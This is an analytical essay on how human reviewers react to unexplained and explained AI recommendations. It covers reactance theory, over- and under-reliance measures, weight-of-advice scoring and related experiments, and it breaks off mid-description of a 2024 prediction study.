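# Reactance to unexplained AI recommendations and what it means for oversight design

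## Machine advice, human reviewers and how reliance is measured

Psychological reactance is an unpleasant drive to restore a freedom of choice that a person feels is threatened or lost. The psychologist Jack Brehm set out the theory in 1966, and researchers have since used it to explain why people resist rules, health campaigns and unwanted advice. A growing share of advice now comes from software. An AI system recommends something, and a human reviewer must accept, reject or change its output. Often the advice is unexplained, meaning that it comes without reasons, evidence or any account of how the system produced it.

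Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026) describes a dispute over an AI alert in the emergency department of St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada. An elderly woman had just arrived with dangerously low blood pressure when the hospital's AI system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The charge nurse told Adam Hart, another nurse, to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the patient's collarbone and warned that her kidneys could not cope with the fluid, which might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead anyway because of the alert, but Hart refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

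This is Hart's account, and the hospital said it could not comment on a specific case. The account doesn't establish whether the woman had sepsis, so the flag may have been right and the fluids still the wrong treatment. Hart had a clinical reason to refuse, and nothing in the story requires reactance as an explanation. It would be reactance if the pressure itself, rather than the catheter, had made him want to refuse, but the two would look much the same to a bystander.

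The pressure in such cases can come from an institution's rules rather than the software. In 2023, *Nurses vs. AI* in Becker's Hospital Review described how Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse in Sacramento, received a sepsis alert that she was sure was wrong. She thought the algorithm had not accounted for her patient's leukemia, but hospital rules required her to follow the sepsis protocol unless a physician approved an override.

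Algorithm aversion is distinct from reactance. It means preferring a human's advice or decision to an algorithm's, even when the algorithm does as well or better. A nurse who dismisses a flag but would act on the same warning from a colleague with no better record shows aversion, whether or not she feels pushed. The opposite also happens, and is called algorithm appreciation after the title of a paper by Logg, Minson and Moore (2019). They gave people identical numerical advice under different labels, and people gave it more weight when the label named an algorithm.

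A natural remedy for a case like Hart's is to have the system give its reasons. The Scientific American article argues that AI tools should identify the signals behind an alert and not just present a score, and Suchi Saria, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, told the magazine that people will not use a system they find unintelligible. Written as a rule, this becomes a justification requirement, under which the AI system must give the reviewer reasons for its output. Some laws already impose roughly similar duties. Saria's argument, though, is about whether people will use the system. Nurses who get reasons may act on more alerts, which is good when the alerts are right. Whether the reasons also help them notice the wrong ones is a separate question.

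### Four outcomes

A recommendation is right or wrong, and the reviewer accepts or rejects it.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct acceptance | Under-reliance |
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Correct rejection |

Over-reliance means accepting AI advice that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting AI advice that is right. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 papers reporting experiments on the subject and found that 13 measured over-reliance but only 8 measured under-reliance. The imbalance matters because a warning label or a delay can reduce over-reliance just by making people reject more advice, whether right or wrong.

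Discernment is the acceptance rate for right advice minus the acceptance rate for wrong advice. A reviewer who accepts everything or rejects everything has a discernment of zero. One who accepts 90% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice has a discernment of 60 percentage points. Researchers more often use the term "appropriate reliance", but its definition varies across the literature, as *Explain To Decide* (2023) noted and Raees and Papangelis still found three years later.

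An experiment with used cars shows why both rates are necessary. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge whether asking prices were reasonable or too high, with advice from the language model GPT-5.1 that was right in exactly three cases out of four. One group saw only the model's overall verdict. Another group also saw its separate verdicts on the photographs and the specifications, with a written explanation for every verdict. Accuracy was 61.8% with the bare verdict and 66.9% with the fuller display. People who saw the fuller display accepted right advice more often (77.4% against 67.8%), but they also accepted wrong advice more often (64.6% against 56.2%). Discernment, the gap between the two rates, was 12.8 points with the fuller display and 11.6 with the bare verdict, so the main difference was that people agreed with the model more.

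The arithmetic behind this is general. In a task with two possible answers, where the system is right with probability *p*,

accuracy = *p* × (acceptance of right advice) + (1 − *p*) × (1 − acceptance of wrong advice).

If both acceptance rates rise by the same amount *x*, discernment does not change and accuracy changes by (2*p* − 1)*x*. With *p* at 0.75, accuracy rises by half as much as agreement. Overall acceptance in the car experiment was about 9 points higher with the fuller display, so the extra agreement alone accounts for roughly 4.6 of the 5.1 points of improvement. If the system had been wrong more often than right, the same rise in agreement would have lowered accuracy. Even the group with the fuller display scored below the 75% that a person would have scored by accepting every verdict.

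The table leaves out the reviewer's opinion before seeing the advice. A nurse who already suspects sepsis when a sepsis flag appears has not relied on the flag. Ten of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed therefore use measures that start from the person's first decision. Under this approach, which *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also follows, over-reliance means giving up a correct first decision for wrong advice, and the opposite error is keeping a wrong first decision despite correct advice. These measures give better evidence that the advice changed the decision. However, they require a recorded first decision, which workplaces often lack, and asking for one may change how people treat the advice that follows.

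### Weight of advice, and the backfires it can hide

Many tasks ask for a number, and there a person can go part of the way towards the advice. In the usual procedure the participant makes an estimate, sees the advice and then gives a final estimate. The weight of advice is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the person moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

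If a person first estimates 100 and then receives advice of 140, a final answer of 110 covers 10 of the 40 units between them, which gives 0.25. A final answer of 100 gives 0 because the person ignored the advice. A final answer of 90 gives −10 ÷ 40, or −0.25, which is a backfire because the person moved away from the advice.

People usually keep more of their own view than they give up. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*. On average, participants moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the description of the advisor suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (2024) addresses how such averages can mislead. The average is 30% if ten people each move 30% of the way, but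 also if seven ignore the advice and three adopt it completely.

If reactance drives people away from advice, it should show up as negative weights, but researchers commonly eliminate these. Bailey and colleagues report that studies typically adjust such values to zero, which makes the average always positive and biases results towards finding that people take advice. Logg and colleagues cut values below 0 and above 1, citing prior practice. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* (2018) did the same to the 4.17% of its observations that fell outside that range. Other studies use absolute differences, which don't distinguish movement towards advice from movement away from it. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* (2016) used this method, under which the final answer of 90 in the example counts as +0.25, the same as the answer of 110. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*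 (2018) used it too, and also removed the 3% of cases in which the final estimate fell outside the span between the first estimate and the advice.

How a study handles negative weights can determine whether the same people look stubborn or open-minded. Suppose that ten people start at 100 and see advice of 140, and that five end at 120 and five at 90. The true average weight is 0.125. Setting negative weights to zero raises it to 0.25, using absolute differences raises it to 0.375, and dropping the five people who moved away from the advice raises it to 0.5.

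Studies differ in how they treat negative weights. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) and *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a 2025 experiment with dermatologists, both read a negative weight as a move away from the advice, though the second caps weights at −1 and 1. *Advice-Taking for Objective Face Age Estimates Relative to Subjective Face Trustworthiness Estimates* (2025) keeps weights down to −1.3 and discards lower ones. Some trimming is reasonable because, as *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) points out, the ratio becomes unstable when the advice is close to the first estimate. Someone who starts at 100, sees 101 and ends at 98 gets a weight of −2, even though their estimate barely changed.

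Bailey and colleagues think researchers have lost few backfires this way, since most final estimates fall between the first estimate and the advice. The 3% and 4.17% above are consistent with that. But a stranger's guess at the distance between two cities doesn't threaten anyone's freedom, so a low rate of backfire in that kind of task is weak evidence about a nurse whose superior has just repeated an order. A negative weight doesn't prove reactance either, because second thoughts and typing errors also produce negative weights. Reactance is a motive, and people can feel it strongly and still comply, so an experimenter has to measure it separately.

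Almost every measure also misses backfires among people whose first answer matched the advice. When the first estimate equals the advice, the formula divides by zero and the researcher must drop the case, as happened with 4.64% of observations in the 2018 study of advice discounting. In a yes-or-no task, only people who initially agreed with the advice can move away from it, and measures based on initial disagreement exclude them.

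### Trust, acceptance and accuracy

A trust rating is an answer on a questionnaire, an acceptance rate records what people did with the advice, and accuracy compares their final decision with the truth. Papers too often treat these measures as interchangeable. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, a 2025 study in which clinicians estimated gestational age with a model's help, notes that many researchers treat weight of advice as a measure of trust. The study instead uses weight of advice to measure reliance and a questionnaire to measure trust, which seems sounder.

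Trust and acceptance can differ widely, as in Beebe's case, where the rules required her to follow the protocol even though she had no faith in the alert. Preferring one advisor's advice also may not change behaviour. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants discussed how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. They preferred the AI's advice to a human's, but neither advisor changed how they split the money.

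Accepting advice also does not necessarily make an answer more accurate. If the true value in the earlier example is 90, the person who backfired has the best answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) treats weight of advice and the share of people who switch to the AI's answer as measures of how much people rely on a system, not of whether they should. *When AI advice agrees or disagrees with human judgment* (October 2026) likewise does not equate weight of advice with decision quality.

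Because these outcomes are measured on different scales, researchers often convert them to a standardised mean difference (d, g or SMD), which is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of scores. In the first experiment by Logg and colleagues, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, saw advice of 163 pounds and guessed again. The average weight of advice was 0.45 among people told the advice came from an algorithm and 0.30 among those told it came from other people. The standard deviations were 0.37 and 0.35. Dividing the difference of 0.15 by a spread of about 0.36 gives d = 0.42. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average person in the algorithm group would have moved further towards the advice than about two thirds of the other group.

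A d of 0.42 is a moderate effect by the usual conventions. It has no units, so it can be compared with an effect from a quite different task, but it doesn't measure whether participants were right to move their estimates. In this experiment they were, since the true weight was 164 pounds. A d of 0.42 for trust ratings would mean something very different for a hospital than the same d for discernment. Any backfires in this experiment were entered in the calculation as zeros.

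### Kinds of explanation

An explanation is anything shown with a system's advice that gives reasons, evidence or an account of how the system works. The main kinds differ widely, and the sepsis flag can illustrate them. Feature weights show how strongly each input pushed the model towards its output, for example blood pressure a great deal and age a little. Examples show past patients with similar records and what happened to them. A counterfactual gives a change in the inputs that would have changed the output, such as the blood pressure at which the flag would not have appeared. A written argument gives reasons for the output in prose. Source evidence is the underlying material, such as a laboratory result or a line from a doctor's note, from which the reviewer draws her own conclusion.

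An explanation that presents a case for the system's own output is a justification. Written arguments from language models are usually justifications, as were the explanations in the car experiment. Mishra and colleagues had GPT-5.1 give each verdict with a short rationale, using only the photographs in one request and only the specifications in another.

These forms differ in what a reviewer can check. Feature weights and counterfactuals describe the model, and even a faithful description may not settle whether this patient needs fluids. Source evidence is about the patient. A written argument may be too, but it need not match the process that produced the verdict, and a fluent argument for a wrong answer can read much like one for a right answer. Raees and Papangelis also point to work on imperfect explanations, in which right advice comes with a wrong explanation or the reverse, so a careful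 reviewer might reject good advice because the reasons given for it were bad.

Hart based his objection on the catheter he saw at the bedside. Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that models will never have all the data a clinician has. If the catheter was missing from the woman's electronic record, no explanation drawn from that record would have included it. A list of feature weights might still have helped by showing Hart that dialysis was not one of the model's inputs.

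## What theory predicts about unexplained and explained advice

Brehm's theory describes four steps. People start with a freedom, something they know they may do and feel able to do. A threat then makes the freedom harder to use, or a ban removes it. Either one arouses reactance, which drives people to restore the freedom. *Don't Tread on Me* (Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues, 2026) reviews six decades of research on these steps.

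Reynolds-Tylus (2019) notes in *Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication* that people feel no reactance over a freedom they never believed they had. A nurse who never had the authority to overrule a sepsis alert should therefore feel less reactance than a colleague who lost that authority when the hospital installed the software, even though both now work under the same rule.

The direct way to restore a freedom is to do what the threat discourages. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of underage college students who drank more after the drinking age rose from 18 to 21. Psychologists call this a boomerang effect, or a backfire when the threat comes from advice. People may also restore a freedom indirectly, by coming to like the forbidden option more, disparaging whoever made the threat, or exercising a related freedom. A reviewer could accept every alert and then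 criticize the software to her colleagues, and her acceptance rate would not reveal her reactance. If attempts to restore the freedom keep failing, people may stop feeling reactance and give up, which in a reviewer would look like over-reliance.

Reactance should be stronger when the threatened freedom is important and the threat is severe. Brehm also expected it to grow with the share of a person's freedoms under threat, but the evidence is thin. A 1970 experiment supported the idea and a 1975 one did not. Researchers have studied the wording of messages far more. Messages with "must" or "should" arouse more reactance than messages with "perhaps" or "maybe", and in a 1991 experiment by Bensley and Wu, forceful anti-drinking messages increased students' drinking more than mild ones did.

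People also resist more when they think someone means to persuade them, when that person has power or authority over them, and when they are the direct target. In a 1962 study by Walster and Festinger, smokers agreed more with a message playing down the link between smoking and lung cancer when they thought the speaker did not know they were listening. The study predates Brehm's theory and measured agreement, so reactance is only one possible explanation of the result.

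In a 2021 experiment by Rosenberg and Siegel, a controlling message aroused more reactance than a supportive one in people who felt safe and certain beforehand, but not in people who felt uncertain. This finding may matter more for expert reviewers. If confidence in one's clinical judgment has the same effect, an experienced nurse might resent an order that a nervous trainee would follow.

### Measuring a motive

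In 1981 Jack Brehm and Sharon Brehm wrote that researchers could not measure reactance directly. According to Reynolds-Tylus, researchers then too often blamed reactance when a message failed or backfired, without any independent evidence of it. This reasoning is circular because the failure they wanted to explain was also their only evidence of reactance.

In 2005, Dillard and Shen used two experiments, on flossing and on student drinking, to compare four accounts of reactance: anger alone, negative thoughts alone, both with separate effects, and both so intertwined that their effects cannot be told apart. The intertwined account fitted best, and a 2013 meta-analysis by Rains, covering 20 studies and 4,942 people, supported it. In the original procedure for measuring reactance, participants rate how angry, irritated, annoyed and aggravated a message made them. They also write down their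 thoughts, and coders count the negative ones.

Anger and negative thoughts alone don't establish reactance, since bad grammar or an ugly font can produce both. Researchers therefore also ask whether people felt their freedom was threatened. *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, a trial with 4,013 participants, included the items "The message tried to pressure me" and "The message tried to make a decision for me." If a sepsis alert irritates a nurse because it is the fortieth that day, her irritation is reactance only if she also feels that the alert threatens her freedom to decide.

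Other scales treat reactance as a personality trait. The best known is the 14-item Hong scale, which includes statements such as "I find contradicting others stimulating." *Adapting psychotherapy to patient reactance level* (2018) pooled 13 controlled studies with 1,208 patients and found that highly reactant patients did better with less directive therapists (a large effect, *d* = 0.79). But critics argue that trait scales explain little and may only measure emotion. A high score also can't show that a particular refusal came from reactance.

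The meta-analyses of forceful language give moderate support to the theory. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) pooled 33 studies from 2005 to 2024. Forceful language correlated with anger at 0.21, with negative thoughts at 0.17 and with reactance overall at 0.20. A correlation of 0.20 corresponds to a *d* of about 0.4, close to the effect of the algorithm label in the first experiment by Logg, Minson and Moore. Anger correlated with persuasion at −0.23, and negative thoughts at −0.18. If forceful wording affected persuasion only through anger, the correlation between wording and persuasion would be tiny, at about −0.05 (0.21 × −0.23).

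*Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) pooled 35 health studies with 10,658 people, and its findings mostly fit the theory too, though results varied widely between studies. Petrova (2026) reports in *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* that the link from reactance to persuasion was consistent but weak, and that the number of forceful features in a message did not predict how strongly people reacted.

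These results may not fully apply to reviewers. Most of the studies concern people's own habits, such as smoking or drinking, while a reviewer judges someone else's case as part of a job. The studies also measure persuasion mostly through attitudes and intentions, and a lower score can mean that people were less convinced rather than that they moved toward the opposite view. So there is good evidence that pressure arouses reactance, but much less that reactance makes persuasion backfire.

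### Opposite predictions about reasons

People who receive a recommendation without a reason have to guess why it was made, and they may guess that the adviser wants compliance. A reason can also limit the threat to their freedom, because someone who takes over a decision "because this is an emergency" implies that they won't do so once the emergency is over. On this view, unexplained advice should feel more like an order than explained advice does.

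Ge and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Standard Defaults*, tested a similar idea with preselected options. They asked 158 people to choose between two laundry detergents in a simulated online shop, where the environmentally friendly one cost about a fifth more. About 47% chose it when the shop preselected nothing, 71% when the shop preselected it without a reason, and 91% when the shop preselected it and added a note giving reasons. A second experiment linked the note's advantage to people being less likely to suspect manipulation and feeling less compelled.

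The unexplained preselection still drew people towards the recommended product, so the missing reason did not cause a backfire. It's unclear how much of the note's effect came from the reason, because the note also said that the ordinary detergent was an appropriate choice for people who did not put the environment first. Health researchers have tested this kind of permission to refuse by itself, with lines like "The choice is yours", and found that it reduces the sense of threat in some studies but not in others. *Don’t touch that dial* (2023), an experiment with smart thermostats, likewise found more anger and negative thoughts when a justification was missing, but weaker evidence that people felt more threatened.

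Brehm's theory also supports the opposite prediction, that explaining advice increases reactance, because a long justification is a more obvious attempt to persuade than a bare verdict and people resist more when they notice such an attempt. Catapano, in *15 reasons you should read this article!* (2023), describes three experiments on the number of arguments. In one, 369 people saw a social media post that gave either three or nine arguments for a brand of coffee. Nine arguments made the post's author seem more expert but also more biased. They led to slightly better attitudes to the coffee but no difference in interest in trying it. With restaurant reviews, the two impressions cancelled out completely. These experiments support only part of the prediction, because they did not measure felt threat and the extra arguments never made people less favourable overall. The title of the journal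 article, *Fifteen Reasons You Should Read This Paper* (2025), does refer to perceived "persuasive intent", which should strengthen reactance.

An experiment could test both predictions by giving reviewers the same verdict with no reason, a brief reason or a long argument, and measuring how threatened they feel. If reviewers resent not getting a reason, felt threat should fall with a brief reason and stay low with a long argument. If argument feels like pressure, felt threat should rise with the long argument. Both could be true, in which case the brief reason would arouse the least reactance.

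*A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2022) showed that a justification can also backfire without any reactance. In its game, a judge has to decide whether five hidden sticks, each between one and nine inches long, average more than five inches. A contestant can see all five sticks and wins if the judge says "longer". The contestant reveals one six-inch stick. By itself, that stick favours "longer". But a contestant with a longer stick would have shown it, so the other four are probably no longer than six inches and the average is probably below five.

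Of the 723 participants, 67% expected contestants to show their strongest evidence. When these people saw weak evidence, their average belief in the contestant's case was 34.7 on a scale from 0 to 100, so the evidence had pushed them against the case. People without that expectation did not reliably show the effect. A reviewer could reason the same way, calmly and perhaps correctly, about an AI system that always argues for its own output. She could conclude that if this is the best case the system can make, the output is probably wrong.

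### Other causes of rejection

Reactance is only one possible reason for a rejection, and most of the others are more ordinary. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* lists three motives for resisting a message: threatened freedom, reluctance to change, and concern about deception. There are several more possible reasons for rejecting AI advice, and each should produce different evidence.

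| Cause of rejection | Observation that would separate it from reactance |
|---|---|
| Confidence in one's own view | Rejection tracks the confidence people stated before they saw the advice, and is as common for a mild suggestion as for an order |
| Distrust after an error | Rejection rises after people see the system make a mistake, however gently it words its advice |
| Effort | Rejection falls when accepting takes less work, with the wording unchanged |
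| Information the AI lacks | Rejections cluster where the reviewer can name a fact missing from the system's inputs, and stop once the system has it |
| Inference from a weak argument | The same argument does not backfire when it comes from a source with no stake in the answer |
| Algorithm aversion | People accept the same advice, in the same words, when they think a human gave it |

Reactance, by contrast, should change when only the pressure to accept the advice changes. Varying the wording is a slightly imperfect test of this, because "perhaps" also suggests that the advisor is less sure, and people have good reason to give less weight to unsure advice. A better test keeps the verdict and its stated confidence the same and varies only whether the reviewer is free to refuse. When she can't refuse, she should feel a greater threat to her freedom, followed by anger and negative thoughts.

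We can't tell whether reactance played any part in Hart's refusal without knowing whether he would have accepted the fluids more readily if the charge nurse had only suggested them. The causes can also combine. In Rosenberg and Siegel's experiment, the people who reacted against control were those who felt certain, so confidence may make reactance more likely as well as being a reason in itself to reject advice.

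Finding a backfire in a yes-or-no task requires a comparison group that receives no advice. If 60% of that group choose "sepsis" but only 50% of people who see a sepsis flag do, the flag has backfired. Researchers also have to keep such results when they score the data. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared people with and without advice for part of its data, but it set the acceptance rate to zero wherever people had moved away from the AI's recommendation.

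### When an explanation informs

Even an explanation that removes all reactance may not help anyone judge the advice. What it can contribute is evidence about whether the advice is right, and Bayes' rule gives the amount:

odds after reading = odds before reading × P(explanation given right advice) ÷ P(explanation given wrong advice)

Suppose a system is right 80% of the time and produces a convincing explanation for 90% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. Because convincing explanations are equally likely in both cases, a reviewer who reads one should still be 80% sure that the advice is right. If she now feels 95% sure, the explanation has made her more confident without giving her any evidence that the advice is right.

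If convincing texts accompany 90% of right answers but only 45% of wrong ones, a convincing text doubles the odds that the advice is right to 8 to 1, or about 89%. An unconvincing text is now informative too. It accompanies 10% of right answers and 55% of wrong ones, so it lowers the probability that the advice is right to about 42%. In a yes-or-no task, a reviewer who accepts the advice when the text convinces her and rejects it otherwise will be right 83% of the time, only 3 points better than accepting everything. She could gain more by using the text to decide which cases to investigate. Unconvincing texts make up 19% of cases, and if she could settle all of those by her own investigation, her accuracy would reach 91%.

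Whether this helps also depends on how accurate the system is. If the system is right 95% of the time, advice with the same unconvincing explanation still has a 78% chance of being right. If accepting wrong advice is as bad as rejecting right advice, and she can't investigate further, she should still accept the advice, so the explanation doesn't change her decision.

The quality of an explanation depends largely on how often wrong advice comes with one that looks just as good. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that explanations are useful only as far as they let a person verify the answer, and that in most tasks no kind of explanation makes verification easy. In the formula, checking makes the ratio larger. Suppose a sepsis flag cites a laboratory result that the nurse can open. If the citation holds up for 90% of right flags and only 10% of wrong ones, the ratio is 9, and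 a citation that holds up raises the probability that the flag is right from 80% to about 97%. The same citation is much less useful to a nurse who has no time to open it.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove that an ideal reader who already has a model's inputs and output gains nothing from an explanation computed from them, because the computation can't add information. Real reviewers are not ideal readers, so an explanation may still help them get more out of the information they have. When Guo and colleagues applied their method to medical records and chest X-rays, explanations that showed similar past cases carried more information about the diagnosis than two common kinds of feature weights, but all of them carried far less than the patient data.

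Guo and colleagues also distinguish what an explanation could contribute in principle from what it adds to the person's own judgment. In Hart's case, an explanation that attributed the sepsis flag to the patient's low blood pressure might have been accurate, but it would have told him little he didn't already know.

### The same rise in agreement at three levels of accuracy

As in the car experiment, an explanation can improve results mainly by making people agree with the AI more often, and it is then easy to mistake for one that helps them tell right advice from wrong. Take a yes-or-no task in which an explanation raises the acceptance of right advice from 70% to 85% and the acceptance of wrong advice from 40% to 55%. Discernment, the gap between the two acceptance rates, stays at 30 percentage points. When the AI is right 80% of the time, accuracy without the explanation is 0.8 × 0.70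 + 0.2 × 0.60, or 68%. With the explanation it is 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.45, or 77%. At the same acceptance rates, the gain shrinks for less accurate systems and becomes a loss for those that are right less than half the time.

| How often the AI is right | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68% | 77% |
| 50% | 65% | 65% |
| 20% | 62% | 53% |

Experiments can come close to this pattern. In another comparison from the car experiment, Mishra and colleagues found that written explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, while people still overrode wrong advice about 40% of the time. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) describes an earlier experiment in which explanations improved decisions when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong.

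The overall rate at which a reviewer follows a system's advice limits how accurate her decisions can be, but generally doesn't determine their accuracy. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the range of accuracy possible at each rate. If a system is right 80% of the time and a reviewer follows 80% of its advice, her accuracy can range from 60%, if she rejects only correct advice, to 100%, if she rejects only incorrect advice. If she follows 90%, the range narrows to 70% to 90%. If she follows all of it, her accuracy is 80%, the same as the system's.

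An AI system can be much less accurate on the cases that reach a reviewer than it is overall. This could happen if software settles the easy cases automatically and passes on only the doubtful ones, so a system that is right on only 20% of the cases a reviewer sees may still be worth using. In the example, the explanations would produce a 9-point gain in a trial on ordinary cases, where the AI is right 80% of the time, but a 9-point loss on doubtful cases where it is right only 20% of the time.

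## Surveys and experiments on reactance to AI advice

Reactance theory can explain why someone would resent a bare verdict and why they would resent a long argument, so it takes data to find out which of these people resent in AI advice. In *How Autonomy of Artificial Intelligence Technology and User Agency Influence AI Perceptions*, Oh, Nah and Yang surveyed 297 people about the AI applications they were using. The more autonomous people thought an application was, the more they felt it threatened their freedom and the more reactance they reported. Their attitudes didn't suffer overall, because they also thought more autonomous applications were better tailored to them, which cancelled out the effect of reactance. The link between autonomy and felt threat was stronger among people with a greater sense of their own agency, which fits Rosenberg and Siegel's finding that control provokes people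 who feel certain.

A survey like this can't show what people do with advice. A driver may call her navigation system bossy and still take every turn it suggests. The survey also covered only applications in current use, so it missed people who had deleted one because they found it overbearing. The correlation doesn't show that autonomy causes reactance, since people who dislike an application for some other reason may rate it as both more autonomous and more threatening.

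Sankaran, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Peoples' Perception of Autonomy and Reactance in Everyday AI Interactions*, varied whether recommendations came with an explanation. They showed 328 people videos of someone using eight fictitious applications, including a film recommender, a thermostat, a navigation system and a social media feed. Half saw versions that gave a short reason for each recommendation. After every video, participants rated statements about how a user might react, such as "Users might become angry when the system restricted their freedom of choice."

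The explanations made almost no difference to average reactance, which was 2.85 on a five-point scale with them and 2.83 without, even though participants had clearly noticed them. Explanations lowered reactance by about 0.36 points for the navigation system but raised it by about 0.26 for the thermostat, so the two effects largely cancelled out in the average.

Sankaran and colleagues suggest that reasons matter more when a recommendation takes effect at once, but this can't explain why the effects went in opposite directions, because they describe the thermostat's adjustments as immediate too. The questionnaire may partly explain the difference. One of its five reactance items asked whether the system might irritate users by pointing out things that were obvious to them, and an unnecessary explanation could raise that score without threatening anyone's freedom. Participants were also guessing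 at a stranger's feelings and didn't have to accept or refuse anything.

### Influence that nobody notices

Low reactance may also mean that people haven't noticed a threat to their freedom. *Technology Paternalism and the Reactance Deficit* argues that opaque AI can restrict people's choices without setting off the reaction that would normally protect them. In its experiment, 137 people shopped online for a T-shirt with a budgeting app. Depending on the group, the app did nothing, nudged them, or restricted their choices reversibly, irreversibly or covertly. Participants gave their reactions straight after shopping, and again after reading about AI-supported decisions and how paternalistic these can be. The study reports evidence of a "reactance deficit", in which people have difficulty reacting against highly paternalistic systems.

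The argument is sound for covert restrictions, because a person can't resent the loss of an option she never knew about. The evidence for it is harder to interpret. Reading about paternalistic AI may have prompted people to say they object to it, and people who don't react to a strong restriction may not mind a budgeting app that works as intended.

Unexplained advice differs because the reviewer can see the recommendation and lacks only the reasons. But some AI systems both leave their advice unexplained and hide options. A hospital system might openly recommend one treatment while leaving others off the list, and an explanation that mentioned the omission could then create reactance where there had been none. Reviewers would accept the recommendation less often, though they would arguably be better off knowing about the omission.

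### Expert advice that backfired

The clearest evidence that advice can backfire concerns magazines, not AI. *Reactance to Recommendations* (Fitzsimons and Lehmann, 2004) reports four experiments with University of Pennsylvania students. In the first, 130 students read about four possible granola bars.

| Bar | Taste (out of 10) | Calories |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7.5 | 125 |
| B | 8 | 365 |
| C | 9 | 220 |
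| D | 6 | 150 |

Bar C tastes better and has fewer calories than B, and A is better than D on both measures. The sensible choice is therefore between A and C, and 124 of the 130 students picked one of them. Before choosing, each student read one strong recommendation for or against either B or C, from either *Health and Fitness* magazine (the expert source) or a shopper at a mall taste test. The table shows the share of students who chose C.

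| Recommendation | From the magazine | From the shopper |
|---|---|---|
| For C | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Against C | 92.9% | 58.8% |
| For B | 86.7% | 61.1% |
| Against B | 70.6% | 68.8% |

Students chose C most often when the magazine told them not to, or when it recommended the plainly worse B. They also found those decisions harder and less satisfying. The shopper's advice had no significant effect. Fitzsimons and Lehmann had expected this difference because they thought people pay more attention to a credible source and so feel more threatened when it contradicts them. If they are right, a reviewer would react most strongly against an AI system that she otherwise respects.

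The groups were very small. The 92.9% is 13 of 14 students and the 70.6% is 12 of 17, and a Fisher's exact test on those counts alone gives a *p* of about 0.18. The statistical support comes from the pattern across all the groups and from a second question about how students would divide three free bars. They chose an average of 2.71 of bar C when the magazine advised against C and 2.12 when it recommended C. No group chose without advice, so the best available baseline is the roughly 60% who chose C after hearing from the shopper.

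The second experiment is the most persuasive because it varied students' freedom to choose their sample. All 90 students read the magazine's advice for or against bar C. Some were told beforehand that they might receive samples of whichever bar they chose, and others that any sample would be picked at random. When the choice was real, 95.0% chose C after advice against it and 65.2% after advice in its favour. When the choice had no consequences, 44.4% chose C after advice against it and 75.0% after advice in its favour. Brehm's theory predicts that advice will work normally in this way when people have no freedom to lose. Students who defied the magazine in a real choice were also unusually confident that they had chosen well.

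A real choice also gives people more reason to pay attention, and Fitzsimons and Lehmann concede that the second experiment can't rule out attention as an explanation. Closer attention would explain why students rejected bad advice, but it less easily explains why the advice made them more likely to do the opposite.

The third and fourth experiments compared people who scored high and low on the Hong scale of trait reactance. Among 119 students choosing granola bars, 79.3% of high scorers chose C after advice against it, compared with 35.7% of low scorers. Among 99 students choosing a small car, 92.0% of high scorers and about 52% of low scorers chose the best model after *Car and Driver* magazine advised against it. When the advice was favourable, high and low scorers did not differ significantly in either experiment. Students appear to have filled in the scale after making their choice,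 so going against the advice may have led some to rate themselves as more rebellious.

Every student in these experiments got a recommendation without an explanation. Fitzsimons and Lehmann suggest that a retailer might reduce reactance by pointing to the specific features behind its advice, but add that this could also backfire by changing how much weight customers give those features. They tested neither possibility, and they did not ask the students whether the advice had threatened their freedom. The experiments therefore give fairly good evidence that unexplained expert advice can backfire when it contradicts what people can see for themselves, but no evidence that the missing explanation was the cause.

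### Predictions of a person's own decision

Gorny, Groos and Strobel (2024), in *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?*, asked 754 people how much of a 200-point endowment, worth £2 in real money, they would send to a stranger. A fairly simple model, trained on about 15,700 decisions from earlier experiments, used details such as age, education and income to predict whether each person would send 0 to 50 points, 51 to 100, or more than 100. In tests on earlier data, it had picked the correct range about 62% of the time.

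One group saw no prediction. A second group saw their prediction before deciding, in a sentence such as "You will send Player B between 51 and 100 Points." In the third group, each person was matched with one of three human overseers from a preliminary survey, who had tried the tool and decided whether to pass on its predictions. Two overseers approved the tool. People matched with the third overseer read that a human expert had not found the tool helpful and had decided not to show them their prediction.

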